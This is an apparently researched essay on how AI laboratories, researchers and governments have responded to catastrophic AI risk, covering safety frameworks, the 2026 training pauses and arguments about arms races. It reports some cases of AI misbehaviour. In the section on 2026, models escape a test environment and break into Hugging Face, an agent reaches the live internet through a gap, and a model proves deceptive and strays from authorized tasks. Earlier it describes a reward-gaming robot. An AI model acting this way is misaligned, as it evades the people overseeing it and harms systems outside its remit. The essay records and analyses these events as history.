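| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 | Binding rule | Law in force |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump's order on early access to models | Stated priority | Voluntary on paper |
| June 2026 | US directive against two Anthropic models | Restraint at real cost, disputable | Partly lifted on 26 June |
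| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Stated priority | Nonbinding, first deadline 31 December |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | Stated priority | Declaration |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi* essay | Mention, for | Essay in a party journal |
| 23 November 2026 | Guterres's call for a global framework | Stated priority | Appeal to states |
| 4 December 2026 | FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Binding rule only if Congress passes one | Two bills and a draft |
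| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Binding rule from that day | Signed, not yet in force |

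## What the laboratories did, and the fear that warnings would start a race

Some of the companies that build advanced AI worried about its risks years before governments did, because their founders had read the warnings or knew the people who wrote them. A laboratory's record can include statements, spending and restraint, but not binding laws.

### Founders who were already worried

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about the company, told the writer Yascha Mounk that Legg and Hassabis had met at a lecture on AI safety. In an interview on LessWrong in 2011, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". He put the chance of badly made AI causing human extinction within about a year of reaching human level at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good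 estimate.

DeepMind's early money also came through people who worried about AI. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm put in £1.4 million. Hassabis later told Elon Musk that a colony on Mars would not protect people if superintelligent machines followed them there. Musk had not thought of this, and soon invested too.

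When Google and Facebook tried to buy DeepMind, the founders set two conditions. Nobody could use its technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions, so in 2014 they sold to Google. They gave up money for the sake of safety, a small, early case of restraint. But the conditions did not slow the research or last. The ethics board first met in August 2015. In 2021 Google's parent company ended talks about giving DeepMind more independence, and *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reported that a board made up mostly of Google executives would review its work. By July 2026 Google had agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons, according to a departing researcher quoted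 in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*. Hassabis himself has lost faith in such arrangements. The LessWrong post *williamkiely's shortform* quotes him from Mallaby's book as saying that a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch".

OpenAI began as a reaction to Google's ownership of DeepMind. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the exchange, which became public through a lawsuit. Altman wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement", and he planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger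 humanity. OpenAI opened as a non-profit that December.

Anthropic followed in 2021. Dario Amodei had led OpenAI's work on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. He thought a billion-dollar deal with Microsoft was making OpenAI too commercial. Metz and colleagues report that he and others asked the board to remove Altman and, when that failed, left to found a laboratory of about fifteen people with much tighter controls. Anthropic later accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google.

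Founding a company out of fear of AI states a priority, but it does not show what the company will give up for it. Anthropic soon gave up an early release of its model Claude. It trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and, as it explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), used it for safety research instead, partly because it did not want to speed up the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company in the world. Anthropic plausibly gave up similar success by waiting, but nobody can tell whether Claude would have achieved it.

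### Paid research, and what other researchers thought

Most AI researchers did not share these worries at first. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), Russell said that many of his colleagues associated the subject with science fiction or took it as an attack on their field, and that they lacked a technical framework for studying it. A few years earlier, a panel of the main American AI association had concluded that the technology was too distant to be of concern.

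*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016 by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI and two universities, was the first safety agenda from major laboratories, and the White House cited it that autumn. It listed five ways a learning system could cause accidents, using a cleaning robot as the example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or disable its vision because it earned a reward whenever it saw no mess. Amodei and colleagues wrote that researchers could study accidents productively without invoking superintelligence. That approach made the work respectable, but it also means that only part of the money spent on it counts as spending on catastrophic risk.

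DeepMind published its own tests in 2017, partly to find out how to turn off an AI that became dangerous and how to prevent harmful side effects (Fortune, 2017). By then both laboratories were committing money and staff to the problem. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) reported that the team never received that share.

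Surveys of AI researchers show concern spreading beyond these teams. Katja Grace, who discussed the work in AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), has led several. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading conferences. Of the 352 who replied, 48% thought society should give safety research a higher priority than it had, and 12% wanted a lower one. In her group's *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which had 738 respondents, 69% wanted a higher priority. The share was 70% in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which drew on 2,778 replies from late 2023.

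Nearly all of this rise had appeared by the 2022 survey, which closed that summer, before ChatGPT was released. Fear had not risen with it. In all three surveys, the median researcher gave about a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Opinion about safety research had therefore shifted for some other reason, perhaps because AI had improved or because the work had become more respectable. The surveys have two weaknesses. Only 15% to 21% of those invited replied, and people who care about the subject may have been more likely to do so. The questions also defined safety research broadly enough to include making models easier to interpret, which someone could favour without fearing catastrophe.

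The best-known changes of mind came in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. They had dismissed Legg's forecast of human-level AI by about 2028. "Both of them thought I was pretty crazy," Legg recalled. A 2023 TIME profile of Legg reported that the two now expected human-level AI within five to twenty years. Hinton left Google in May of that year so that he could speak freely about the danger.

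### From a sentence to a promise

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Von der Leyen later repeated it to the European Parliament. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of the three leading laboratories, signed it, publicly agreeing that the technology they were building might cause human extinction. Hinton and Bengio also signed.

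The statement declared a priority but required nothing of them. Another letter, published two months earlier, had asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the three signed it, and none of their companies stopped. Musk signed it in the same month that he incorporated xAI, a new company to build such models.

The laboratories then began to publish safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do if its models develop certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy appeared in September 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that December and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The approach is sensible because people who disagree about whether AI is dangerous today may still agree on what to do if, for example, a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. In the first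 version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle.

The difficulty is that the company writes, runs and marks the test, and can change the rules. In 2025 OpenAI gave itself room to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace. Vinge had made the same argument about governments in 1993. The argument may be correct, but a promise to pause matters most when rivals are not pausing, and Anthropic dropped its promise before having to keep it. The decision is a retreat from restraint, though nobody can say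 what the company would have done under the old rule.

### Restraint in 2026

OpenAI's framework had a similar clause, and OpenAI acted on it. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed testing environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, on 7 August, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines that level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

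On 18 August, OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company estimated that new monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever was monitored, and it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that the framework had committed OpenAI to pause at this threshold, and that the company had never before paused AI development over safety.

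The August pause reaches the highest level, with some reservations. The danger was closely tied to control, since models had broken out of their test environment and Altman said that unreleased ones were showing "various degrees of misalignment". But the company also had other reasons to stop. Any firm would want to repair its defences after its software broke into someone else's computers, and Andrew Freedman of the safety non-profit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI is the only source for the cost figures. By 1 September it was preparing Astra for release with extra safeguards and rewriting the framework that had required the pause.

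A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published a 186-page report arguing that it did not need to pause as long as it followed its own safeguards. The Axios report called this a reversal of roles, because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* observed that both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first and neither was stopping. Anthropic's refusal to pause is weak evidence of carelessness, since a company with good safeguards would have less need to pause. Outsiders would have to test the safeguards to find out whether Anthropic was careless or well protected.

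OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An AI agent doing a search task in training was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses, reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quoted the company's admission that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI stopped that run at once, and later stopped all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any work in which they used tools. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*.

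This is the clearest case of a laboratory reaching the highest level. A machine got past its confinement, a small version of what Good and Vinge had feared, and OpenAI stopped much more than the faulty run, though only for a short time.

On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. Shelving a nearly finished product over alignment problems also counts as restraint at real cost, though a model that deceives its users is a bad product too. The cost was probably weeks of sales, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out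 in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

On the same day, the Center for AI Safety put outside pressure on Anthropic by releasing a statement that called it "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cited the withdrawn promise to pause. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organizers counted over a thousand signatories within a week. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they can't all have meant the same thing by signing.

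| Date | What the laboratory did | Attention level | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | DeepMind's founders sold on safety conditions | Restraint at real cost, to the founders | Conditions eroded |
| 2015 | OpenAI opened as a non-profit | Stated priority | For-profit company added in 2019 |
| 2016–2017 | First safety agenda and DeepMind's safety tests | Money and staff | Research continued |
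| 2022 | Anthropic held back Claude | Restraint, cost unproven | Released in 2023 |
| May 2023 | Three laboratory heads signed the extinction statement | Stated priority | No pause followed |
| 2023–2024 | First safety frameworks | Stated priority | Companies revised them |
| February 2026 | Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause | Retreat | Criticism in November |
| August 2026 | OpenAI paused some training | Restraint at real cost | Partly resumed after two weeks |
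| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI paused work on its most capable models | Restraint at real cost | Resumed without live internet |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Restraint at real cost | Successor released in November |

### The fear that attention would do harm

In his 2011 interview, Legg also said that people's awareness of the risks from AI was "too low" compared with the ideal, but he called awareness a double-edged sword. He thought that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, the world might be "risking some kind of arms race" if large companies or governments "start to secretly panic".

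He described a race as a danger that might accompany widespread worry if there was panic behind closed doors, but he did not quite predict that warnings would cause one. He also did not recommend silence, since he thought awareness was too low.

The philosopher David Chalmers had reported something similar from West Point, the American military academy. He asked cadets and staff whether the United States would try to prevent the creation of human-level AI because of the risk of an intelligence explosion. They agreed that it would not, because holding back would only make a foreign power more likely to create such AI first. Chalmers thought an arms race might begin once people understood the potential consequences.

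The economist James Miller gave the fullest version of this argument in his book *Singularity Rising* (2012), which he quoted in the discussion of a LessWrong post, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*. He argued that an obedient superintelligence would give its owner control of everything, including the power to shut down rival projects, so countries might race at full speed even if they knew that haste could destroy the world. They might fail to reach an agreement even if they badly wanted one, because they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected.

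The argument depends on how much coming second is worth, as a small example shows. Suppose two countries are racing, a safe victory is worth 100 points to the winner, and a catastrophe is worth nothing to anyone. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both are careful, 30% if one hurries and 50% if both do. If there is no catastrophe, a country that hurries alone wins nine times out of ten, and the two have equal chances if both hurry or neither does. If coming second is worth nothing, a country that hurries alone can expect 0.7 × 0.9 × 100, or 63 points. The last column shows what happens if coming second to a rival whose AI works safely is worth 60 points.

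| What the two countries do | Expected points if second place is worth 0 | Expected points if second place is worth 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 45 | 72 |
| This country hurries, its rival is careful | 63 | 67 |
| This country is careful, its rival hurries | 7 | 45 |
| Both hurry | 25 | 40 |

If second place is worth nothing, each country does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so both hurry and each ends up with 25 points instead of 45. Raising the value of second place to 60 makes caution the better choice whatever the rival does, even though the technology is just as dangerous. Miller's conclusion thus depends on the belief that losing the race is nearly as bad as a catastrophe. The LessWrong post made the related point that there would be no reason to race if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which of them won.

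This also explains why warnings could either discourage a race or encourage one. Haste looks more dangerous to a government once it is persuaded that AI may escape control, but coming second looks worse if it is persuaded that the first to build AI will rule the world. Early warnings usually included both claims. As one commenter on the post wrote, "One can't warn of the dangers of AI, without bragging of their power".

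Participants in that discussion disagreed about whether they should be having it. A friend of the post's author had argued that if the idea of an AI arms race became widely known, governments might take it seriously and start racing sooner, leaving less time for safety work. One commenter thought governments might overlook AI until it was too late for them to build it first, and suggested encouraging this. The author had consulted people privately before posting, and judged that a wider discussion among safety advocates would do more good than harm. He was less sure about telling governments, but did not rule it out. He thought two governments could at least negotiate a treaty and punish each other's cheating over time, whereas many private developers would find it much harder to cooperate.

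Others doubted that a treaty could work, because nobody could detect a few programmers. In one of Miller's scenarios, an American president gives up on mutual inspection because each country would show the other a fake project while continuing the real one in secret. The president also has little hope of spying on the Chinese project, which has only twenty engineers. Russell expected in 2014 that building superintelligent AI would take significant infrastructure, which would make it easier to police than engineered diseases. So far Russell has been closer to the truth, because leading models need data centres that are hard to hide, although a government could still conceal what it runs inside them.

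### Did the warnings start the race?

There is good evidence that the warnings helped create the companies that now compete. Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who thought an AI disaster had a double-digit chance of killing everyone this century, said in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) that the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups, commercial or not. He later invested in DeepMind and Anthropic. In effect, each new company increased the number of competitors while offering itself as a safer alternative to the one before.

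OpenAI was competing from the start. In the week it opened, Altman reported that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's new staff huge counteroffers, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the published emails had warned Musk that giving AI research away might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that the company would become less open as it came closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for now, partly because it helped recruitment.

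Even safety research may have sped up AI development. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly developed a method of training AI by having people compare pairs of its attempts at a task and choose the better one. The method was meant to help machines learn goals that are hard to specify. OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which Google hurried to match. Amodei, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on the method, had raised a similar possibility in 2011, during Tallinn's conversation with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. When Tallinn compared safety work to defusing a bomb, Amodei answered that, with so little understanding of the bomb, the actions meant to defuse it might be "the ones most likely to set off the bomb".

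Some safety researchers now think their own movement is partly responsible for the AI race. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with people in the field, interviewees were asked what mistakes the movement had made. One common answer was that it had supported leading AGI companies, which had resulted in a race. The interviewees did not reach a consensus on this or any other mistake.

The usual reply is that others would have built the technology anyway. Altman was already making this argument in an email in May 2015, and the commercial history strongly supports it. In 2012 Hinton and two students, whose work was not driven by fears of extinction, auctioned their services among Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and DeepMind. DeepMind soon dropped out, and Google won at $44 million. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, Thiel stopped investing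 in DeepMind by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Russell told GiveWell in 2014 that a marginal improvement in an algorithm could be worth billions of dollars. In 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

Some people also came to AI for reasons other than the warnings. Legg first formed his forecast after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by Ray Kurzweil, an enthusiast for the technology, and took it seriously enough to begin a doctorate on AI in 2003. Without Yudkowsky, he might well have tried to build AGI with funding from someone else. The warnings seem to have mattered more to OpenAI, since fear of what Google might do with AGI was one of Musk's main reasons for backing it.

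But the complaint is about when AI would arrive and with how many competitors, not whether it would arrive, and the reply is much weaker on timing. The LessWrong review reports that around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much models would improve by becoming larger, and fell behind for a while, while OpenAI saw it sooner. As late as 2022, Bill Gates doubted that large language models could work, until OpenAI showed him one that got 59 of 60 questions right on an advanced biology test. If even well-informed people in the industry were missing the opportunity, a world without OpenAI might have reached the same point a year or more later. It might also have had less safety research and no laboratory willing to pause, so it is hard to say whether the delay would have been worthwhile.

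The race has since become a reason for laboratories to make weaker promises. In Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace discussed whether AI is really an arms race and whether calls to slow down would mostly restrain the most conscientious developers. Anthropic gave the second concern as its reason for withdrawing its pledge. OpenAI has asked for rules that would bind all laboratories, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes its argument that a company holding back alone can fall behind.

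Legg was therefore right that a race might accompany widespread concern, but the companies raced openly. They announced their models, published their scores and competed for investors, and some of their founders had been worried before the mainstream was. Whether warnings made AI arrive sooner is unsettled, but more evidence could help. Internal plans from Google, Microsoft and Baidu would show how much they intended to spend on general-purpose AI before DeepMind and OpenAI became rivals, and whether they spent more in response. The OpenAI emails show how much such documents can reveal. Historians could also measure how far other laboratories were from the same results when OpenAI published its own. If several were within months of them, the warnings changed who led the race but hardly its speed, whereas if the nearest was years behind and working on something else, the people who tried to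 prevent a dangerous technology brought it closer.

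## The 2013 argument that visible progress would bring a response

Shane Legg expected mainstream researchers to start worrying about AI eventually, and feared what might follow. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, was less sure that powerful people would respond usefully. In 2013 he asked LessWrong readers whether they could trust the world's "elite decision-makers" to handle the creation of human-level AI without the special efforts that Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought necessary. The answer mattered to MIRI because a small charity could add little if politicians and chief executives were going to do nearly everything possible anyway.

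Muehlhauser listed some reasons for worry and then, for the sake of argument, made the case for hope. He credited its basic structure to Carl Shulman, a researcher who studied the future of AI, and noted that Shulman did not necessarily endorse the details. The argument has four steps:

- If people can see AI coming, elites will probably take safety measures.
- People probably will see it coming.
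- So elites will probably take safety measures.
- If elites take safety measures, the creation of AI will go well.

Muehlhauser warned that the argument was rough and not deductively valid. One weakness is that each step can be probable while the whole chain is not. If each of the first two steps has a 70% chance of being right, the chance that people see AI coming and elites then act is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%.

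He doubted every part of the argument. He wrote that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning. He saw a more than 10% chance that AI would arrive without visible signals, and he thought the elites' safety measures would likely be insufficient. In a second post, *Elites and AI*, he answered "probably not" and collected other people's opinions, mostly from his own circle.

### Whether people would see it coming

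Muehlhauser gave several reasons to expect visible signals. New ideas in AI usually need years of adjustment before they work well. Performance in vision, speech, games, data compression and robotics had mostly improved along smooth curves. Contests in which machines match people influence public opinion and should become more frequent as AI gets closer. Researchers could chart a system's ability to improve itself, which is probably as hard to build as human-level AI in general and so should not appear early on its own. If an AI project succeeded, researchers at the time would probably understand why.

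Paul Christiano's main scenario also depends on visible progress. He imagined machines taking over work until people did a negligible share of it, and he thought humans would then be very unlikely to keep control of the world economy. But he expected serious onlookers to understand where things were heading well before human-level AI existed, and the public and governments to study the problem extensively. He also expected capable researchers to move into more relevant work, as he did himself. According to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for the podcast AXRP, Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went on to run OpenAI's language model alignment team. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute made him its head of AI safety.

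The signals of progress came, mostly as smooth improvement. People will not be able to say that AGI arrived without notice, whatever date they eventually give for it. Researchers found that language models improve predictably as developers use more computing power to train them, a pattern they call scaling laws. Amodei writes that these laws now have over a decade of evidence behind them, and that in only four years models have gone from hardly being able to program to doing most of the coding at the leading AI companies.

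Even so, Muehlhauser's doubt was reasonable. If he had assigned a probability of exactly 10% to an arrival without signals, his Brier score would be 0.1², or 0.01, which is very good.

A commenter on the post asked whether the signals were already there, since machines in 2013 could beat people at many tasks that take intelligence. The argument leaves much open, because a signal is useful only to people who know what it means, and researchers understood these signals years before legislators did. In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that already showed what larger size could do. Senators began discussing extinction in 2023, after ChatGPT had let anyone with a browser try a similar system. Someone who watched only the research would have expected governments to respond about three years earlier than they did.

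### Whether the powerful would act

The case for expecting elites to act rested partly on precedent, since governments had taken effective measures against asteroids and were spending heavily on climate change. Information was also becoming easier to get. The most interesting reason was that elites would act out of selfishness, because a minister who neglects runaway AI may die as a result, while neglecting climate change mostly harms other people, many of them poor and far away.

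A commenter objected that incentives are no better aligned for AI than for climate change. When a laboratory slows down, it alone gives up money, pride and the chance to publish first, while everyone on Earth benefits from the reduced danger. The objection is strong, because fear for their own lives gives people a reason to want the problem solved, but also to hope that somebody else will make the sacrifices.

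Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell researcher, made the fullest optimistic case. He was surprised by how well people had averted disasters, since countries had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons and had used only two. He thought that the most powerful people tend to be the most rational, and that the most rational people are the most likely to notice the danger from AI and work against it. He also believed that scientists had become better at checking for risks since the Manhattan Project, whose physicists had, as far as he knew, done little double-checking before dismissing the possibility of igniting the atmosphere. Other commenters pointed out that the physicists had done calculations before the first test and that a later report set out the analysis carefully, so the example does not show that checking has improved.

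Sinick was optimistic only about how well elites would respond. He expected them to handle the danger about as well as human beings can, which is compatible with a very large danger. For example, he imagined people correctly concluding that AI would almost certainly kill everyone, passing laws to prevent it, and still failing at some point in the next 10,000 years.

MIRI then asked Sinick, the optimist, to test the question against history, and he found evidence against his own view. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) summarizes his early findings on several past dangers. The most telling was the 2008 financial crisis, which he studied mainly through one book by a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. The crisis hurt many powerful people, yet they had failed to recognize the problem, coordinate and prevent it. Senior officials had dismissed a regulator, Brooksley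 Born, who warned about excessive borrowing. Some of the risks fell outside every agency's remit, so each agency could assume that another was responsible. Sinick called this "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would deal with AI successfully.

He also explained that self-interest would help only after people believed the danger was large. Someone who thinks AI is very likely to kill them will act if nobody else does, but someone who thinks the risk is small may agree that it deserves attention and still leave it to others. The median AI researcher's estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome has stayed at about 5%, which is low enough that an official facing an election could easily leave the problem to others.

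Yudkowsky was the best-known pessimist in Muehlhauser's collection, but the evidence quoted there for his pessimism is poor. In 2009 he was asked what kind of competitive or political system would make many squabbling AIs safer than one AI built correctly. He answered "None" and compared the question to asking how to move your legs to walk faster than a jet plane. Muehlhauser took this as extreme scepticism about political elites. A commenter rightly called the inference "a bit of a non sequitur", because Yudkowsky's answer was about whether competing AIs can be safe.

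Yudkowsky stated his view of governments much more clearly in a conversation recorded in January 2014 (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014). He recalled that the physicist Leó Szilárd had got Albert Einstein to send President Roosevelt a letter about the atomic bomb, and that the Manhattan Project followed. If something like that happened again, he said, "modern day Einstein's letter does not get read by Obama". He also thought that prevention gets no funding until something has gone wrong on a large scale. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell disagreed, arguing that a richer and more peaceful society has more institutions and more people free to think about strange dangers. Yudkowsky replied that he would expect this too, but wanted to see evidence for it.

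Some evidence since then favours Karnofsky. Less than three years after that conversation, Obama was discussing general AI with a magazine and his officials had cited a MIRI paper. The officials had read the letter but decided it should have little effect on policy. In 2023 Britain gave £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI although no AI disaster had occurred, which contradicts Yudkowsky's rule about prevention money. That sum is still much less than a single leading laboratory spends.

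A commenter on Muehlhauser's second post proposed putting AI into a boring government department staffed with PhDs in a technical subject, for whom it would be one of the best jobs available. Ten years later Britain set up something close to this, though its researchers came from the leading laboratories and its launch was high-profile.

Governments acted at very different speeds after ChatGPT's release. President Biden's order came eleven months later, the European duties on general-purpose models after about two years and eight months, and California's law after just over three years. Congress has passed no comparable law in four years. Amodei portrays politics as slow and deliberate compared with AI, while allowing that governments often have good reasons not to hurry. Even so, a measure that takes three years addresses models that are by then three years old.

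The retreat of 2024 and 2025 is harder to reconcile with the argument. Models kept improving, yet the American government repealed its one binding rule and its allies took "safety" out of the titles of their summits. If visible progress were enough, official concern should have kept rising. A better reading is that progress creates opportunities to act, and whoever holds office decides whether to take them. This weakens the argument's first step but doesn't refute it, because the same American administration reversed itself within months of seeing what Anthropic's Mythos could do.

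One contemporary forecast of the pace has held up well. In *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?*, a LessWrong dialogue from late 2023, a participant complained that governments were setting up institutions but that "nothing actually concrete has happened". The participant did not expect laboratories to slow down or change much in the following year, but could see how the proposals might lead them to behave quite differently in two or three years. The European duties arrived slightly before that period, California's law took effect during it, and OpenAI paused training towards its end. The forecast was less accurate about the cause, because the pauses owed more to the company's own rules and accidents than to anything a government had proposed.

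Shulman's argument also depends on an unstated condition, that a government must be able to understand a signal before it can respond to it. *Radical Optionality*, a 2026 policy essay, addresses this gap by recommending that governments avoid heavy regulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate competently "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed". Transparency rules, whistleblower protection and definitions that officials can update quickly would help. Optimists in 2013 tended to assume that this capacity would exist when elites wanted it.

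### Whether the measures would be enough

The last step of the argument, from safety measures to a good outcome, had the least support. Muehlhauser suggested that leaders could find the best expert opinion by simple means, such as looking for Nobel prizes. That test became possible in 2024, when Geoffrey Hinton shared the physics prize and Demis Hassabis shared the chemistry prize. Both had signed the statement on extinction, but Hinton had left Google to warn people about AI, while Hassabis runs Google's main AI laboratory. A minister who consulted both men would learn that the danger is serious, but would get little help in deciding what to do about it.

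The other reasons were that arms races can be overcome, that the easiest AI to build might be one whose tendency to act is easy to adjust, and that people could use early AIs to solve the remaining safety problems. The second looked promising for a while, since chatbots mostly act only when prompted. But companies later sold agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, because customers wanted them.

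Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, appears in the collection as an optimist because of remarks she made in a radio discussion that Philosophy Talk first aired on 30 December 2012. In MIRI's transcript of the discussion, *Turbo-Charging the Mind*, she put the odds of avoiding extinction at "40%" and said that many of her colleagues would find that absurdly high. She thought AI was probably not close, so people would have time to think about it. She also argued that everyone had an incentive to cooperate because nobody profits if AI runs away and kills everyone. Her host, the philosopher Ken Taylor, replied that people act on what they believe, so competitors who wrongly expect to profit will race just as hard as if they were right.

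Salamon's biggest reason for hope was her view that the world did not need a coordinated solution, only a good first superintelligence, which "just requires that the winning team do it right". On this view, the outcome might depend on whether the leading laboratory was careful, regardless of whether governments were. People worried about AI founded OpenAI and Anthropic on more or less the same reasoning. Her prediction that AI would get more thought before it arrived has come true. Taylor's reply has also proved right, because companies can earn a great deal from AI before anyone finds out whether it is safe.

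Wei Dai accepted that elites might respond and explained why this might not help. Some ways of controlling an AI, such as reward and punishment, trade or the law, work only while it is no smarter than people. He expected these to work well enough for a time. Their success would give elites a false sense of security, attract more money to AI capabilities, and draw effort away from methods that would still work on a superhuman system. When elites finally saw the difference between the two kinds of methods, they might start a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but the unsolved problems would be philosophical and take a long time, and the world would not have enough identifiable philosophical talent to hire.

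His forecast is partly right so far. Developers do rely heavily on rewards to shape their models' behaviour, and investment in AI has soared. But he described increasingly intelligent systems going into use "without incident", whereas OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026. The company's pauses that year showed caution rather than a false sense of security. Alignment research has also grown, although it is unclear how much of it would still work on a superhuman system.

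By 2025 Wei Dai had refined the argument. His *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* divides safety problems by whether company leaders and policymakers can understand them. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while a problem they understand remains open, but may well deploy it despite problems that are obscure or fall in a common blind spot. He argued that work on the obvious problems may therefore do no good or even some harm, because solving them removes leaders' remaining reason to delay deployment. If so, officials' concern may be a poor measure of progress, since it may cover only the dangers they can see. The argument also depends on the hidden problems being real and serious, which is difficult to check because they are hidden.

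In a companion piece, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, he admitted to "some hopelessness" about getting the relevant people to understand all of these problems, even with the greatest plausible effort. One source of hope was that future AI advisers might understand them. This is similar to the 2013 suggestion that early AIs could help solve the safety problem, but he thinks the AIs would need to be good at philosophy, and that this is neglected too.

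People who have worked closely with the existing measures also doubt them. David Krueger, who helped set up Britain's AI institute, has since described many of the methods as "silly" and "BS", according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, and now wants governments to end the race to superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026 that he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, and that nobody has a strong argument that the companies' safety plans will work. If he is right about the shift, good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence of how later models will behave, a worry Wei Dai raised in 2013.

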